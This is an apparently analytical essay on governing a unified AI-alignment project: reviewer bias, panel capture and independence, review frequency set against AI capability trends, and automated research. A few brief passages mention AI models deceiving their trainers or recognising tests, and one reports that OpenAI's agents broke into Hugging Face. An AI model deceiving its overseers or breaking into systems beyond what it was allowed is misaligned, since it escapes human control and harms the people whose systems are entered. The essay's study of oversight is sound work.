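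Judging the agendas as a set would also help long shots, provided they would fail for unrelated reasons. Many funders instead create separate programmes for risky research, which work much like a protected share. NIH's programmes are small, with 106 awards in 2021, or about 1.4% of the number of R01-type grants that year. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) doubt that funders can meet their goals for high-risk research without also changing how reviewers evaluate proposals. If a unified project reserved a tenth of its budget for long shots but let the usual panel choose them by average score, the panel would probably pick the safest ones.

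Fixed terms remove the review until the term ends, so no panel can wrongly stop work before then. However, Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, use an economic model to show how rewards for effort conflict with rewards for risk-taking. A funder that can observe neither can't tell whether a failed project was bold or its researchers did very little, so protecting researchers from the consequences of failure also weakens their reason to work hard.

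Colleagues inside a unified project should find it easier than a distant funder would to tell whether a team is working seriously, because they would share offices, code and experimental records with it. However, a seven-year term like HHMI's could outlast the project's whole period of useful research.

A panel could instead judge researchers on their past work, which might help people who have unconventional ideas or want to change fields. In alignment, this would favour established researchers, and nobody yet has a record of making very advanced systems safe.

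Few of these remedies have much direct evidence. Azoulay (2023) proposes four randomised trials of ways to reduce the penalty at NIH. A unified project would have too few agendas for such trials, but a fund with hundreds of alignment applications could run one. It could show only half of its reviewers the other reviewers' scores and compare which proposals each half would fund.

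## Who can capture a panel, and how independence can be protected

*Capture* means that people who gain from a panel's decisions control its judgement. Reviewers who underrate risky work, by contrast, may be making an honest mistake. Reviewers can capture a panel by favouring agendas from their own school of thought or by marking down a rival's work. Managers can fill the panel with people who will agree with them. A government or company that dislikes the panel's advice can overrule it or replace its members.

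Some of the remedies conflict. Strict rules against appointing reviewers with an interest in the outcome leave fewer candidates, which makes it easier for managers to control who sits on the panel.

### How much reviewers favour their own field

A specialist in reverse engineering models knows better than most people which projects in that field are sound, but also has reasons to want the field to grow. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area. She concludes that the benefits of their expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from their bias.

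A draft of the study, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), explains how she separated expertise from bias using 93,558 applications for R01 grants between 1992 and 2005. Li counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH already barred applicants' co-authors, advisers and colleagues from reviewing them, so her study is about shared scientific interests, which the rules did not cover.

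Li needed a measure of quality that also worked for rejected applications. R01 applicants usually describe research that is nearly finished, and they often publish it whether or not they win the grant. She looked for papers by the same applicant, on the same topic, that appeared within a year of the review. The grant could hardly have paid for work published so soon. She then counted how often other scientists cited these papers.

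Good scientists also get more citations from everyone, including reviewers, so merit would have looked like favouritism in a simple comparison. Li therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members of a study section serve four-year terms and typically assess eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary members assess one or two. The two groups had similar publication records, and many people served as both. If applicants cited by more permanent members did better, the likely reason was that the reviewers who knew their work had more influence.

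In simplified form, she estimated

chance of funding = *a* + *bR* + *cQ* + *dRQ*,

where *Q* is the application's quality and *R* is the number of permanent members who had cited the applicant. Bias is *b*, the advantage that an applicant gets whatever the quality of the application. Expertise is *d*, the extra effect that quality has on the decision when a permanent member knows the applicant's work.

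The average application had a 21.4% chance of funding. Each additional related permanent member raised that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, of which about 0.5 came from bias. An application would have needed roughly 75 more citations to gain the same 0.5 points through its quality. But reviewers who knew the work also judged its quality more accurately. An extra 100 citations was associated with a 0.67-point higher chance of funding without a related permanent member, and a 1.09-point higher chance with one.

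Li then simulated what would have happened if panels had treated related applicants like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2–3% fewer citations and papers. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports about 3% for the published version of Li's study.

This is a small gain, and differences between panels mattered more than relationships did. In the worst quarter to third of study sections, better applications were less likely to get funded. A unified project might therefore gain more from testing whether its panel can identify the better proposals than from policing panelists' interests.

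The simulation also treats the applications as fixed. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Love quotes Li's worry that researchers who expect a panel to be against their field will put less effort into their work and applications. Some may never enter the field. This loss would not show in a panel's record, because research that was never done cannot be cited.

### Whether alignment would get the same bargain

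Li's study rests on a model of when a panel should listen to a biased specialist. Suppose the quality of applications is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the panel could get a value of 60 by spending the money elsewhere. A specialist knows how good each application is but overvalues work in their own field by 10 points, so they will recommend everything above 50. The panel will wrongly fund some applications between 50 and 60, but it should still follow the advice because the average recommended application is worth 75. If the bias were 40 points, the specialist would recommend everything above 20. The advice would then be worthless, because the average recommended application would be worth 60, the same as spending the money elsewhere.

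Alignment reviewers could be much closer to that point than medical reviewers are. A reviewer who thinks that every agenda but one rests on a false assumption may support almost any competent proposal within the favoured agenda. A declaration of financial interests would not reveal this bias, because the reviewer may not expect to benefit personally.

Their expertise may also be less useful. Li measured how well reviewers recognised the quality of research that was nearly complete. An alignment panel would have to judge whether a method will work on systems that do not exist yet, and specialists may have little advantage in judging that. Since the benefit of expertise only slightly outweighed the harm from bias at NIH, a small drop in that benefit could reverse the result. A project should still consult specialists about whether experiments are sound, but it has less reason to let them decide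 how much their own field matters.

### Rivals on the same panel

Studies disagree on whether reviewers favor proposals close to their own expertise. In a medical school experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, the reviewers closest to a proposal gave it lower scores than the others did, whereas Li found that closeness helped applicants. The results may differ because Boudreau and colleagues hid the applicants' names and measured closeness by subject, while Li's reviewers knew the applicants' names and had already found their work useful enough to cite. Neither study measured whether reviewers deliberately held back a competitor.

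Such reviewers would have a strong motive in a unified project, since each processor one team gets is taken from another. How much harm they could do depends on how the panel combines its scores. If four reviewers give an agenda 8 out of 10 and a rival gives it 1, the mean is 6.6 but the median is still 8. A panel that used the median would also ignore a friend who gave a poor agenda a 10. But it would ignore the two enthusiasts in the earlier example of a divided panel too, and they may have been right. A golden ticket would let a reviewer fund an agenda despite a rival's low score, but a friend could also use one to fund a poor agenda.

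Reviewers can also trade support. On a panel of 12 with five specialists in reverse engineering, four in AI control and three from smaller agendas, the two larger groups could back each other's work and outvote the smaller agendas nine to three every time. Each reviewer could give a plausible scientific reason for every vote. Capping the number of members from any one agenda would make such deals harder but could not prevent them.

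### What happens after an eminent scientist dies

A dominant scientist may keep rivals out without voting against them. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied life-science fields that had lost a star scientist to an early death. Afterwards, the star's collaborators published less in the field, while other scientists published markedly more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The 2015 version of the study covered 452 such deaths and found that papers by non-collaborators rose by 8.6% on average.

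This is good evidence that outsiders hold back while a star is alive, but much weaker evidence that stars reject their work. Azoulay and colleagues describe the outsiders as reluctant to challenge a field's leadership. Many may never have written the paper or applied for the grant, so even a fair panel might have had nothing of theirs to approve. According to the 2015 abstract, outsiders faced intellectual, social and resource barriers, and entered only subfields that were less hostile to foreign ideas. The star's allies could apparently keep outsiders out of a field after the star had died.

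The result also does not show that a field would have done better if it had never had its star. Some stars built the fields that outsiders later joined, and the fall in their collaborators' output was a loss.

Recusal would not be enough for a unified project. If a famous researcher led the largest alignment team, junior staff with a competing theory might keep quiet, even if that researcher left the room whenever the panel discussed a rival approach. The project would have to ask for competing proposals and pay for the first months of work on them. It could also limit how long anyone leads the alignment programme, because a project with a few years to solve the problem cannot wait for leaders to retire.

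### Choosing from a very small pool

Alignment has few experienced researchers, and many have worked for, or received funding from, the companies that a unified project would absorb. Even the Alignment Project, a public fund, has OpenAI and Anthropic among its backers. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that the unified project may have recruited many or most of the companies' employees. She suggests looking for independent experts at a government AI centre and at non-profits such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI. But she notes elsewhere that OpenAI and Anthropic have both commissioned METR to evaluate their models.

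Suppose that 300 people are qualified to judge alignment agendas in detail, and the project hires 150 of them. Of the rest, 90 have recently worked for or received funding from one of the teams under review, which leaves 60. If only half of these are willing and able to get a security clearance, the project has 30 possible reviewers. Two panels of 12, which would let the project test whether its reviewers agree, would need 24 of them.

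Suppose that ten of those 30 people favour the agenda that the project's leaders prefer. If the project draws a panel of nine at random, supporters of that agenda have a 10% chance of holding a majority. If the leaders can first strike eight opponents from the list, the chance rises to 36%. If they choose all nine themselves, they can guarantee a majority while still appointing only qualified scientists with honest opinions.

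Officials could use security clearances to covertly remove candidates from a panel. An official can refuse a clearance, or take a year to grant it, without explaining why to the scientist or the public. In a national project, foreign researchers would find it hardest to get cleared, yet some research agendas may have most of their specialists abroad. Whoever grants clearances should therefore not report to the people whose decisions the panel reviews, and should have to meet a deadline.

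### When a government overrules reviewers

In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, that requires senior political appointees to review new grants before agencies award them. Agencies may still use peer review, but its recommendations are only advisory, and the appointees must use their own judgement rather than routinely defer to them.

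The order justifies this on the grounds that public money should serve the public's interests. It says that agencies have funded ideological projects and unsafe research, and that complicated applications favour institutions that can afford experts to write them. It also calls for agencies to give grants to a wider range of recipients, rather than mainly to the same established groups. This last aim reflects a concern about capture, and the research on eminent scientists' deaths gives that concern some support.

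In 2026, the White House budget office proposed a rule that would make the review by political appointees a permanent regulation for all discretionary awards. 27 UNIHTED, written anonymously by current and former NIH staff, argues that the rule's goal is to replace scientific review with political decisions. It also objects to NIH's closure of the advisory council of its Center for Scientific Review on 1 April 2025. Outside scientists and NIH officials had sat on the council since 2011, and it had helped simplify the criteria for judging applications and bring in younger reviewers.

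The council closed weeks after another presidential order told officials to look for advisory committees the government could do without, in order to shrink the bureaucracy. 27 UNIHTED reports that the Center has also lost outside checks on its rules. Before NIH centralised its reviews, a committee of review officials from across the agency advised on rule changes, and the institutes' directors had to approve them. The Center no longer needs either. The group also claims that some other councils now include allies of the administration who lack the necessary expertise. This is one side's account, and the motives it describes are harder to check than its facts.

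Both sides have a point, because the order covers two kinds of decision. Elected politicians have a strong claim to decide what public research is for. They can reasonably prioritize diabetes over a rarer disease, and voters can remove them if they choose badly. Their claim to decide whether an experiment will work is much weaker. An appointee who rejects a well-rated project may prefer other goals or doubt that the project will work, and outsiders can't tell which unless the appointee has to give a reason.

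This difference would matter even more in a government's AI project. Ministers could legitimately decide how much delay the country should accept for safety. If they also decided whether a method can detect a deceptive model, their desire to train the next model might lead them to believe that the method works.

A funder can also weaken a panel without dismissing anyone, by making service less attractive. NIH pays reviewers $200 per meeting day and nothing for the dozens of hours they spend reading beforehand. According to 27 UNIHTED, it has also ended an arrangement that gave regular members more time to submit their own grant applications. If busy scientists decline to serve, the panel will gradually fill with people who have fewer other demands on their time.

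### A board with powers in law

Hastings-Woodhouse would protect her project's board by having Congress create it. Its members would be civilians with technical expertise and the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. The board could refuse to let the project train a larger model or use a new one for research. The most serious decisions would need a supermajority.

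Hastings-Woodhouse wants experts to be full members because of what happened in 1945. The Interim Committee, which advised the American president on nuclear energy and the use of the atomic bomb, had a panel of four physicists. They were not members of the committee, and it did not have to follow their recommendations. She says officials set up the panel partly to appease scientists who opposed using the bomb first. Many scientists on the project disagreed with the panel's conclusion about using it on Japan and said so in a report and a petition, but the government could still say it had consulted scientists.

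Her model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate must confirm them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. By law, members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. Facility managers have no formal role in choosing who inspects them.

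Two parts of this model would work less well for AI. Limits on party membership don't balance schools of thought, since five members from both parties could all believe in the same alignment agenda. Expertise is also harder to define. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against judging it by machine learning publications, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She would choose members for their understanding of those risks. But in the same survey, familiarity with the ideas strongly predicted how people perceived the risk, so choosing members this way would partly select them for their opinions.

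Formal appointment does not guarantee that members can stay, either. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, are appointed through a very similar process. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, years before his term was due to end.

The nuclear weapons board has less power than the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. The Department of Energy must give it access and respond to its recommendations, but need not accept them. That arrangement may suit a panel that divides resources. Someone deciding whether a model is safe must be able to refuse approval, but dividing staff and processors depends on detailed knowledge of what the rest of the project is doing. If the panel had full access and managers had to respond to its recommendations, managers would still be responsible for the result but could no longer reject its advice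 without saying so.

### Outsiders with clearances

The United States already has a group of outside scientists who advise on secret work. JASON, founded in 1960, consists mostly of university researchers, many of whom hold security clearances. They meet each summer to study technical questions for defence, intelligence and energy agencies. They keep their academic jobs, so their careers do not depend on the government, and they choose new members themselves.

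JASON's independence has caused conflict with the agencies that fund it. In 2002 DARPA ended its support after JASON refused new members the agency had proposed, and another part of the Pentagon took over. In 2019 the Pentagon moved to end its main contract with the group, and the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons stepped in to keep JASON going.

JASON survived both times because it had more than one customer. A panel inside a unified project would have only one, so Congress or the project's member governments would need to give it several years of funding that the project's leaders could not withdraw. Letting members choose their successors would keep managers from packing the panel, but it could also preserve whichever school of thought had the most members at the start. JASON mostly answers questions that agencies put to it. An alignment panel limited to such questions might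 spend its time on small disputes while the project's leaders made the largest decisions without it.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators can see failed experiments and early results that a visiting panel would miss, but they may also come to like their colleagues and need the company's goodwill to do their jobs. Both promises were voluntary, so a company that disliked an evaluator's findings could restrict that person's access. Evaluators who judge model safety would not necessarily have a say in which research the company funds, but a review panel could use what they learn.

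### What each safeguard costs

A project could combine several safeguards, but some of them exclude the people who understand the work best.

| Safeguard | Main danger it reduces | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Reviewers favour their own school or block a rival | High in a small field |
| Fixed terms | One group dominates for years | Moderate, as experienced reviewers leave |
| Several appointing bodies | Managers choose compliant members | Low, if each body knows the field |
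| Reviewers from adjacent fields | A small field judges itself | High on importance, lower on method |
| Published dissent | A majority or a manager hides disagreement | None directly, though reviewers may be less frank |
| A duty on managers to answer | Leaders ignore advice | None |

Recusal is the usual remedy, but it probably has the greatest drawbacks here. A milder version that let specialists give evidence but not vote would help less than it seems to, because much of a reviewer's influence comes before the vote. Li points out that at NIH, the assigned reviewers' first assessments set the starting point for the panel's discussion. An alignment panel could ask for first assessments from one specialist who believes in the agenda and one who doubts it, and leave the vote to people with no stake in either side.

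The project could instead try to measure each reviewer's bias and subtract it. Suppose a reviewer scores four agendas from their own school and eight from other schools, and that individual scores typically differ from the panel's view by 2 points for unrelated reasons. Even if the reviewer favoured their own school by 1.5 points, scores from one round would not be enough to distinguish this from chance, because the standard error would be about 1.2 points. Detecting the bias would take about four rounds, and the reviewer might have left by then. Reviewers who knew about the correction could also exaggerate their scores to cancel it out.

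Fixed terms work best if they are staggered, so that some members always remember why the panel made its earlier decisions. But if members could not return, a small field would soon run out of replacements. With two-year terms, a pool of 30 could supply three successive panels of nine, enough for six years. Allowing people back after a gap would ease the shortage.

The project's leaders, its board and a national academy of sciences could each appoint a third of the panel, with no power to reject one another's choices. The leaders would still have people on the panel who understood their plans, but their appointees would not be a majority. The arrangement would fail if one government controlled all three bodies.

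Cryptographers, statisticians and safety engineers could fill some panel seats. They have no alignment agenda to defend, and they can tell whether a proof is valid or an experiment has proper controls. They would find it harder to judge whether a sound result matters, and might rely on whichever specialist explained it most persuasively. A project should therefore give them time to learn the subject and to question specialists who disagree with each other.

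Panels should protect people who dissent as well as publish their views. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure for employees who raise technical objections. Three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, examine the objection. The employee can appeal, and can stay anonymous by having someone else present the case. An alignment team could use this procedure if it believed a hostile reviewer had misrepresented its work, and reviewers could use it if managers had misreported the panel's advice. In a secret project, the public might see only the vote and a short summary, while the board and the relevant legislators read the full minority opinion.

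Managers who reject the panel's advice should have to reply within a few weeks and say whether they dispute its evidence or have different aims. A project should adopt this rule whatever else it does, because it excludes nobody from the panel. The reply should go to the board as well as the panel, since a panel that can complain only to the managers who overruled it has little leverage. Managers who dispute the evidence should also predict the results of their choice, so that the board can later check who was right.

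## How often to review when AI changes within months

Even an independent panel's advice goes out of date. A project that reviews its agendas too rarely keeps funding work that a new model has made pointless. If it reviews them too often, researchers spend their time writing reports and the panel gets more chances to stop good work. NASA has tried two review intervals and learned mostly about the burden on the teams under review.

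### NASA's move from two years to three

NASA was comparing its ageing missions by 1997, according to its *Senior Review Reports*, and in 2005 Congress required it to do so every two years. A decade later, NASA asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to review the interval. Their report, *Extending Science* (2016), found that a two-year cycle put an "excessive burden" on NASA, its mission teams and its panels. The committee recommended three years, with lighter technical checks in between. It thought four or five might be too long, because both the science and the condition of a spacecraft can change in that time.

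The chapter *Review of Extended Missions by NASA* reports that teams typically spent up to six months of every two years preparing for a review and presenting at it. Shorter proposals would not have helped much, since some teams said they would spend the saved time arguing about what to leave out.

Congress changed the law in March 2017, and the U.S. Code's *Assessment of science mission extensions* now requires "triennial" reviews. NASA's *Planetary Mission Senior Reviews (PMSR)* lists full reviews in 2016, 2019 and 2022, and an extra review of two missions in 2020.

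The case for three years rests on what managers, panel chairs and mission teams told the committee, not on a comparison of the science produced under shorter and longer review cycles. The European Space Agency, which runs similar spacecraft, reviewed its missions every two years. Its representative called this a compromise and said some people wanted annual reviews.

Each review is also slow. Mission teams get about four months to write their proposals, and the committee wanted panels to receive them at least six to eight weeks before meeting the teams. Nearly six months therefore pass between NASA's call and the meeting.

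### Calendars at NIH and CERN

NIH holds three rounds of review a year, but each application takes more than four months to get through. Applications that arrived in summer 2025 were due to reach the institutes' councils in January 2026, so applicants would wait about half a year before NIH could make an award. CERN took 16 months to choose between SHiP and its rivals after the committee met to discuss their letters of intent.

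Scheduled reviews can also be interrupted. In *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review*, Reed counts more than 370 meetings that NIH cancelled between 1 October and 14 November 2025. Over 11,000 reviewers had agreed to assess more than 24,000 applications at those meetings. NIH cannot make awards without peer review, so the stoppage delayed funding as well as advice. Reed thought that dropping a whole round would harm applicants and research, and NIH rescheduled the meetings instead.

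A unified project could lose its panel for a few months in the same way, for example if a government shutdown kept reviewers at home while training continued. It would need a rule for whether teams keep their resources in the meantime. Letting resources lapse without a review could stop every agenda at once after one missed meeting, while letting them continue would give leaders who liked the current division a reason to let reviews slip. The project could let resources continue but give its board the power to convene the panel after a fixed delay.

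### How fast the models change

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress with a *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a task can be before a model's chance of completing it falls to 50%. A two-hour horizon means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually works much faster.

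METR's first plot, in March 2025, showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the doubling time had fallen to four months in the plot METR updated in November 2026. The table compares both rates with the review intervals that other sciences use.

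| Interval | Length in months | Doublings at four months each | Doublings at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, summer deadline to January council | About 6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| CERN, letters of intent to decision on ECN3 | 16 | 4 | 2.3 |
| NASA's old cycle | 24 | 6 | 3.4 |
| NASA's present cycle | 36 | 9 | 5.1 |

Nine doublings would multiply the horizon by 512, but that figure is rough at best because the horizons themselves are uncertain. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more in the set it introduced in January 2026, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are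 improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

METR's estimate of the doubling time seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the measured times people took on the tasks. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If the doubling time is four months, give or take 10%, the horizons would double between eight and ten times in three years. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

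Successive doublings of an AI system's time horizon also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

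The sharpest criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research at OpenAI and Google, and that the gap between forecasts and reality is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports his first claim. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But they succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, whereas in March they had succeeded on only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. By that measure, the length of task they can handle more than doubled in seven months, which makes a three-year review cycle look very long.

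### Why alignment findings may last longer

The time horizon measures how hard a task a model can complete, so its doubling every four months doesn't show that alignment findings go out of date that quickly. Whether a finding still holds depends on other things, such as whether a new model represents a lie in the same way as its predecessor did, or whether it can recognise a test. A method for catching lies can fail on a model only slightly more capable than the last. A mathematical proof remains valid however capable models become, though its assumptions may stop matching them.

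Suppose a finding has a fixed chance of surviving each doubling. If that chance is 95%, the finding has a 63% chance of surviving nine doublings, but if it is 80%, the finding has only a 13% chance. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for alignment research, but a unified project could do so by repeating a sample of old experiments on every new model. The rates would probably differ between agendas, and the project could then review the agendas with the most fragile findings more often.

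### How long to wait between reviews

Suppose that each review costs *c* months of the alignment programme's output and leaves resources perfectly divided. As models change, the division gets worse, and the share of output that the programme wastes rises by *r* each month. If the project reviews every *T* months, the reviews cost *c*/*T* of its output. The wasted share climbs from zero to *rT* between reviews, so it averages *rT*/2. The total loss is

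*c*/*T* + *rT*/2,

which is smallest when *T* = √(2*c*/*r*). With *c* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.02, the best interval is about 7 months. If the division gets worse four times as fast, with *r* = 0.08, it is about 3.5 months.

| Months between reviews | Output lost if *r* = 0.02 | Output lost if *r* = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 54% |
| 3.5 | 18% | 28% |
| 7 | 14% | 35% |
| 12 | 16% | 52% |

Because of the square root, a project whose field changes four times as fast should review only twice as often. Small timing errors also do little harm. When *r* is 0.02, waiting a year instead of seven months loses only two more percentage points.

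The amount of output lost to each review matters as much as the pace of AI. If a review on NASA's scale took half of every team's output for six months, *c* would be 3. With *r* = 0.02, the best interval would then be 17 months, and even at that interval the project would lose 35% of its output. A project that wants frequent reviews therefore has to make them less work for the teams, for example by having reviewers read the teams' ordinary records instead of specially written proposals.

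No one knows *r* for alignment, but a project could estimate it roughly from its own decisions. If a review after six months moved 12% of the resources, and all of that 12% was being wasted by then, *r* would be about 0.02 per month. If the panel moved resources without good reason, the estimate would be too high and would seem to justify meeting more often.

### What each extra review puts at risk

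The formula assumes that reviews never make the division worse, but real panels can mistakenly stop good agendas, and this risk accumulates with each review. If each review has an independent 10% chance of stopping a good agenda, the agenda's chance of surviving three years is 90% with one review, 53% with six and 28% with twelve, the number held under a quarterly schedule.

Extra reviews remove bad agendas sooner. Suppose the panel has a 40% chance of stopping a bad agenda at each review. The next table also includes a rule that ends an agenda only after two negative verdicts in a row.

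| Reviews in three years | Good agenda survives | Bad agenda survives |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 60% |
| Six, one negative verdict is enough | 53% | 5% |
| Twelve, one negative verdict is enough | 28% | 0.2% |
| Twelve, two in a row needed | 90% | 22% |

Under the last rule, quarterly reviews are as safe for good agendas as a single review and much better at removing bad ones. However, a bad agenda always lasts at least three months after its first negative verdict.

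The table assumes that a panel's mistakes are independent, but the same people reading the same evidence will tend to repeat them. In the extreme case they would reach the same verdict every time, so a good agenda would have a 90% chance of surviving any number of reviews, and the rule about two verdicts would give it no extra protection. The second verdict should therefore come mostly from different reviewers, and after the team has had time to produce new results.

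The history of EO-1, a NASA Earth-observing satellite, shows how such a delay can change a panel's recommendation. In 2009 a panel recommended ending the mission but left room for the next review to reconsider. Use of the satellite's instruments then grew significantly, partly because people used them to monitor disasters, and in 2011 the next panel recommended keeping it. EO-1 was still operating in 2016.

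NASA's record also gives some idea of how often panels recommend stopping useful work. The National Academies list nine recommendations to stop missions since 2005, affecting six missions. Panels considered about 290 mission-years in that period. If each review covered two years, they made about 145 judgements, about 6% of which were recommendations to stop. Not all of those were mistakes, so the rate of false stops was probably lower than the 10% in the example. But NASA's panels judge spacecraft that already work, while alignment panels would judge research whose value nobody can confirm yet.

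Frequent reviews would also hurt slow agendas most. A team that needs 18 months to produce its first result would face six quarterly reviews with nothing to show, while a team testing current models would have new results each time. If reviewers are conservative, more frequent reviews would let that bias affect more funding decisions.

### Reports without the power to stop

A project can collect evidence often and still make few irreversible decisions. NASA's Earth Science Division checks the health of its spacecraft and instruments every year between full reviews. For the Hubble and Chandra telescopes, NASA's astrophysics panels have looked mainly at changes since the previous review. An alignment panel could likewise read a two-page report from each team every quarter on what it had learned, which earlier results had failed on the newest model, and what it would do with more resources.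 The panel could then move some processors between teams, but could end an agenda only at a full review.

Moving processors is easier to undo than dispersing a team, but it can still do harm. A panel that took a tenth of a team's remaining processors every quarter would leave it with 66% after a year and 28% after three years, without ever voting to stop it. The project should therefore set a minimum allocation for each agenda that quarterly decisions cannot cut.

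### Reviews that an event sets off

In a *triggered review*, the panel meets in response to an event rather than on a set date. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar system for reporting danger. In her project, technical teams would report to the leadership every quarter, whenever *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list agreed in advance. She designed these reports to catch risks early, but a panel could also use the same three triggers to tell when its last division of resources was out of date.

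If growth in compute triggered reviews, the amount of growth required would determine how often the panel met. According to Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 survey of company safety frameworks, OpenAI repeated its evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. If a project's effective compute grew eightfold in a year, these thresholds would trigger about 3, 1.5 and 1.2 reviews a year. Compute is easy to count, but every alignment finding may still hold for a larger model.

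A trigger tied to an agenda's own assumptions would be more informative. When a team explains what would make its work useless, the project can record that as the event that reopens the decision. For example, a confirmed case of a model deceiving its trainers during ordinary training would trigger a review of iterative alignment and any other agenda that assumes models don't do this. The trigger should fire early, before an approach fails. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the threshold for reporting an ability to be well below the threshold for pausing, and a project could similarly review a lie detector when its success rate slipped from 90% to 80%.

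Events can also justify keeping an agenda. A panel had recommended ending ACRIMSAT, a satellite that measured the Sun's output, but NASA extended the mission after its intended successor, Glory, failed to reach orbit in 2011. NASA also held an extra review to keep QuikSCAT running when a replacement instrument on the International Space Station became unreliable. In a unified project, if the leading method fails, the panel should likewise reconsider agendas it recently cut.

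AI companies already move researchers in response to events, apparently without a panel. OpenAI reports that its researchers' documented effort on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026. Growth picked up after July, when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The shift was quick, but a company reacting to an embarrassing incident may put its new effort into preventing a repeat. A panel could ask whether other work had also become more urgent.

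If leaders alone could trigger a review, they could keep calling reviews of an agenda they disliked until one went against it. A triggered review should therefore be able to expand, shrink or redirect an agenda, but not end it on a first verdict. Triggered reviews can also come when the team is busiest. NASA avoids reviewing a mission around a critical event because the team cannot write proposals and fly a spacecraft at once. An alignment team is busiest when a new model arrives, which is also when the panel most wants the team's results. Delaying the review by about a month would help, and the panel would need some of that time anyway, since METR's evaluation of a new model takes at least one to two weeks.

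### Staggered reviews and a fast route

The project could also stagger its reviews. If it had twelve agendas, it could review three each quarter, so that each was reviewed once a year. Reviewers would have time to read properly, and one bad meeting could not damage the whole programme. But a panel that sees three agendas at a time cannot compare them with the other nine, and any extra resources for a strong agenda would have to come from those three or from a reserve. The panel could address this by meeting once a year to compare all twelve, using the judgements it had made during the year.

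Staggering the reviewers' terms helps the panel remember why it made earlier decisions. NASA's Earth Science Division tries to recruit members for two reviews, with half the panel returning each time. Serving for two reviews is a long commitment on a three-year cycle but would take only a year on a six-month cycle. A small field would soon run out of qualified reviewers at that rate, so an alignment panel would need members to stay for more rounds.

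New ideas need a quicker answer than established teams do. If a project reviewed proposals every seven months, a new idea would wait three and a half months on average, which is nearly one doubling period. Two reviewers could instead decide on small requests for processor time within two weeks, much as ARIA handles its smaller awards. The award would run out at the next full review, when the idea would compete with everything else. Most of these projects would probably fail, so limiting their size matters more than the reviewers' accuracy.

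### When AI systems do the research

Companies already use AI systems in much of their research, which may change the pace that reviews have to match. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and published its findings in November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. METR thought the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. If doubling the pace also doubled the rate at which resources became misallocated, the best interval in the first example would fall from 7 months to 5.

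Automated researchers will speed up some research agendas more than others. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* dealt only with measurable failures, where an agent can try many fixes and keep those that work. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run trained models. Agendas with quick, measurable results will therefore have far more evidence at each review than before, while the agent foundations agenda may have little more than it had last time. A panel that compared progress since the last meeting would move resources towards whatever agents do well. It could correct for this by asking how much a team's human researchers could add, since agents may soon do the measurable work cheaply.

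Agents could also swamp the panel with proposals. Suppose that twelve teams each propose five additions to their basic plans, and that every reviewer spends two hours on each proposal. Each reviewer would need 120 hours, or three working weeks. If agents let each team write fifty respectable proposals, reviewing them as carefully would take thirty weeks, by which time several would be out of date. NIH expected nearly 100,000 applications in its 2026 financial year and already had to discuss a smaller share of them. A unified project could limit each team to five proposals, so that the teams would do the first round of selection themselves.

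### Models as reviewers

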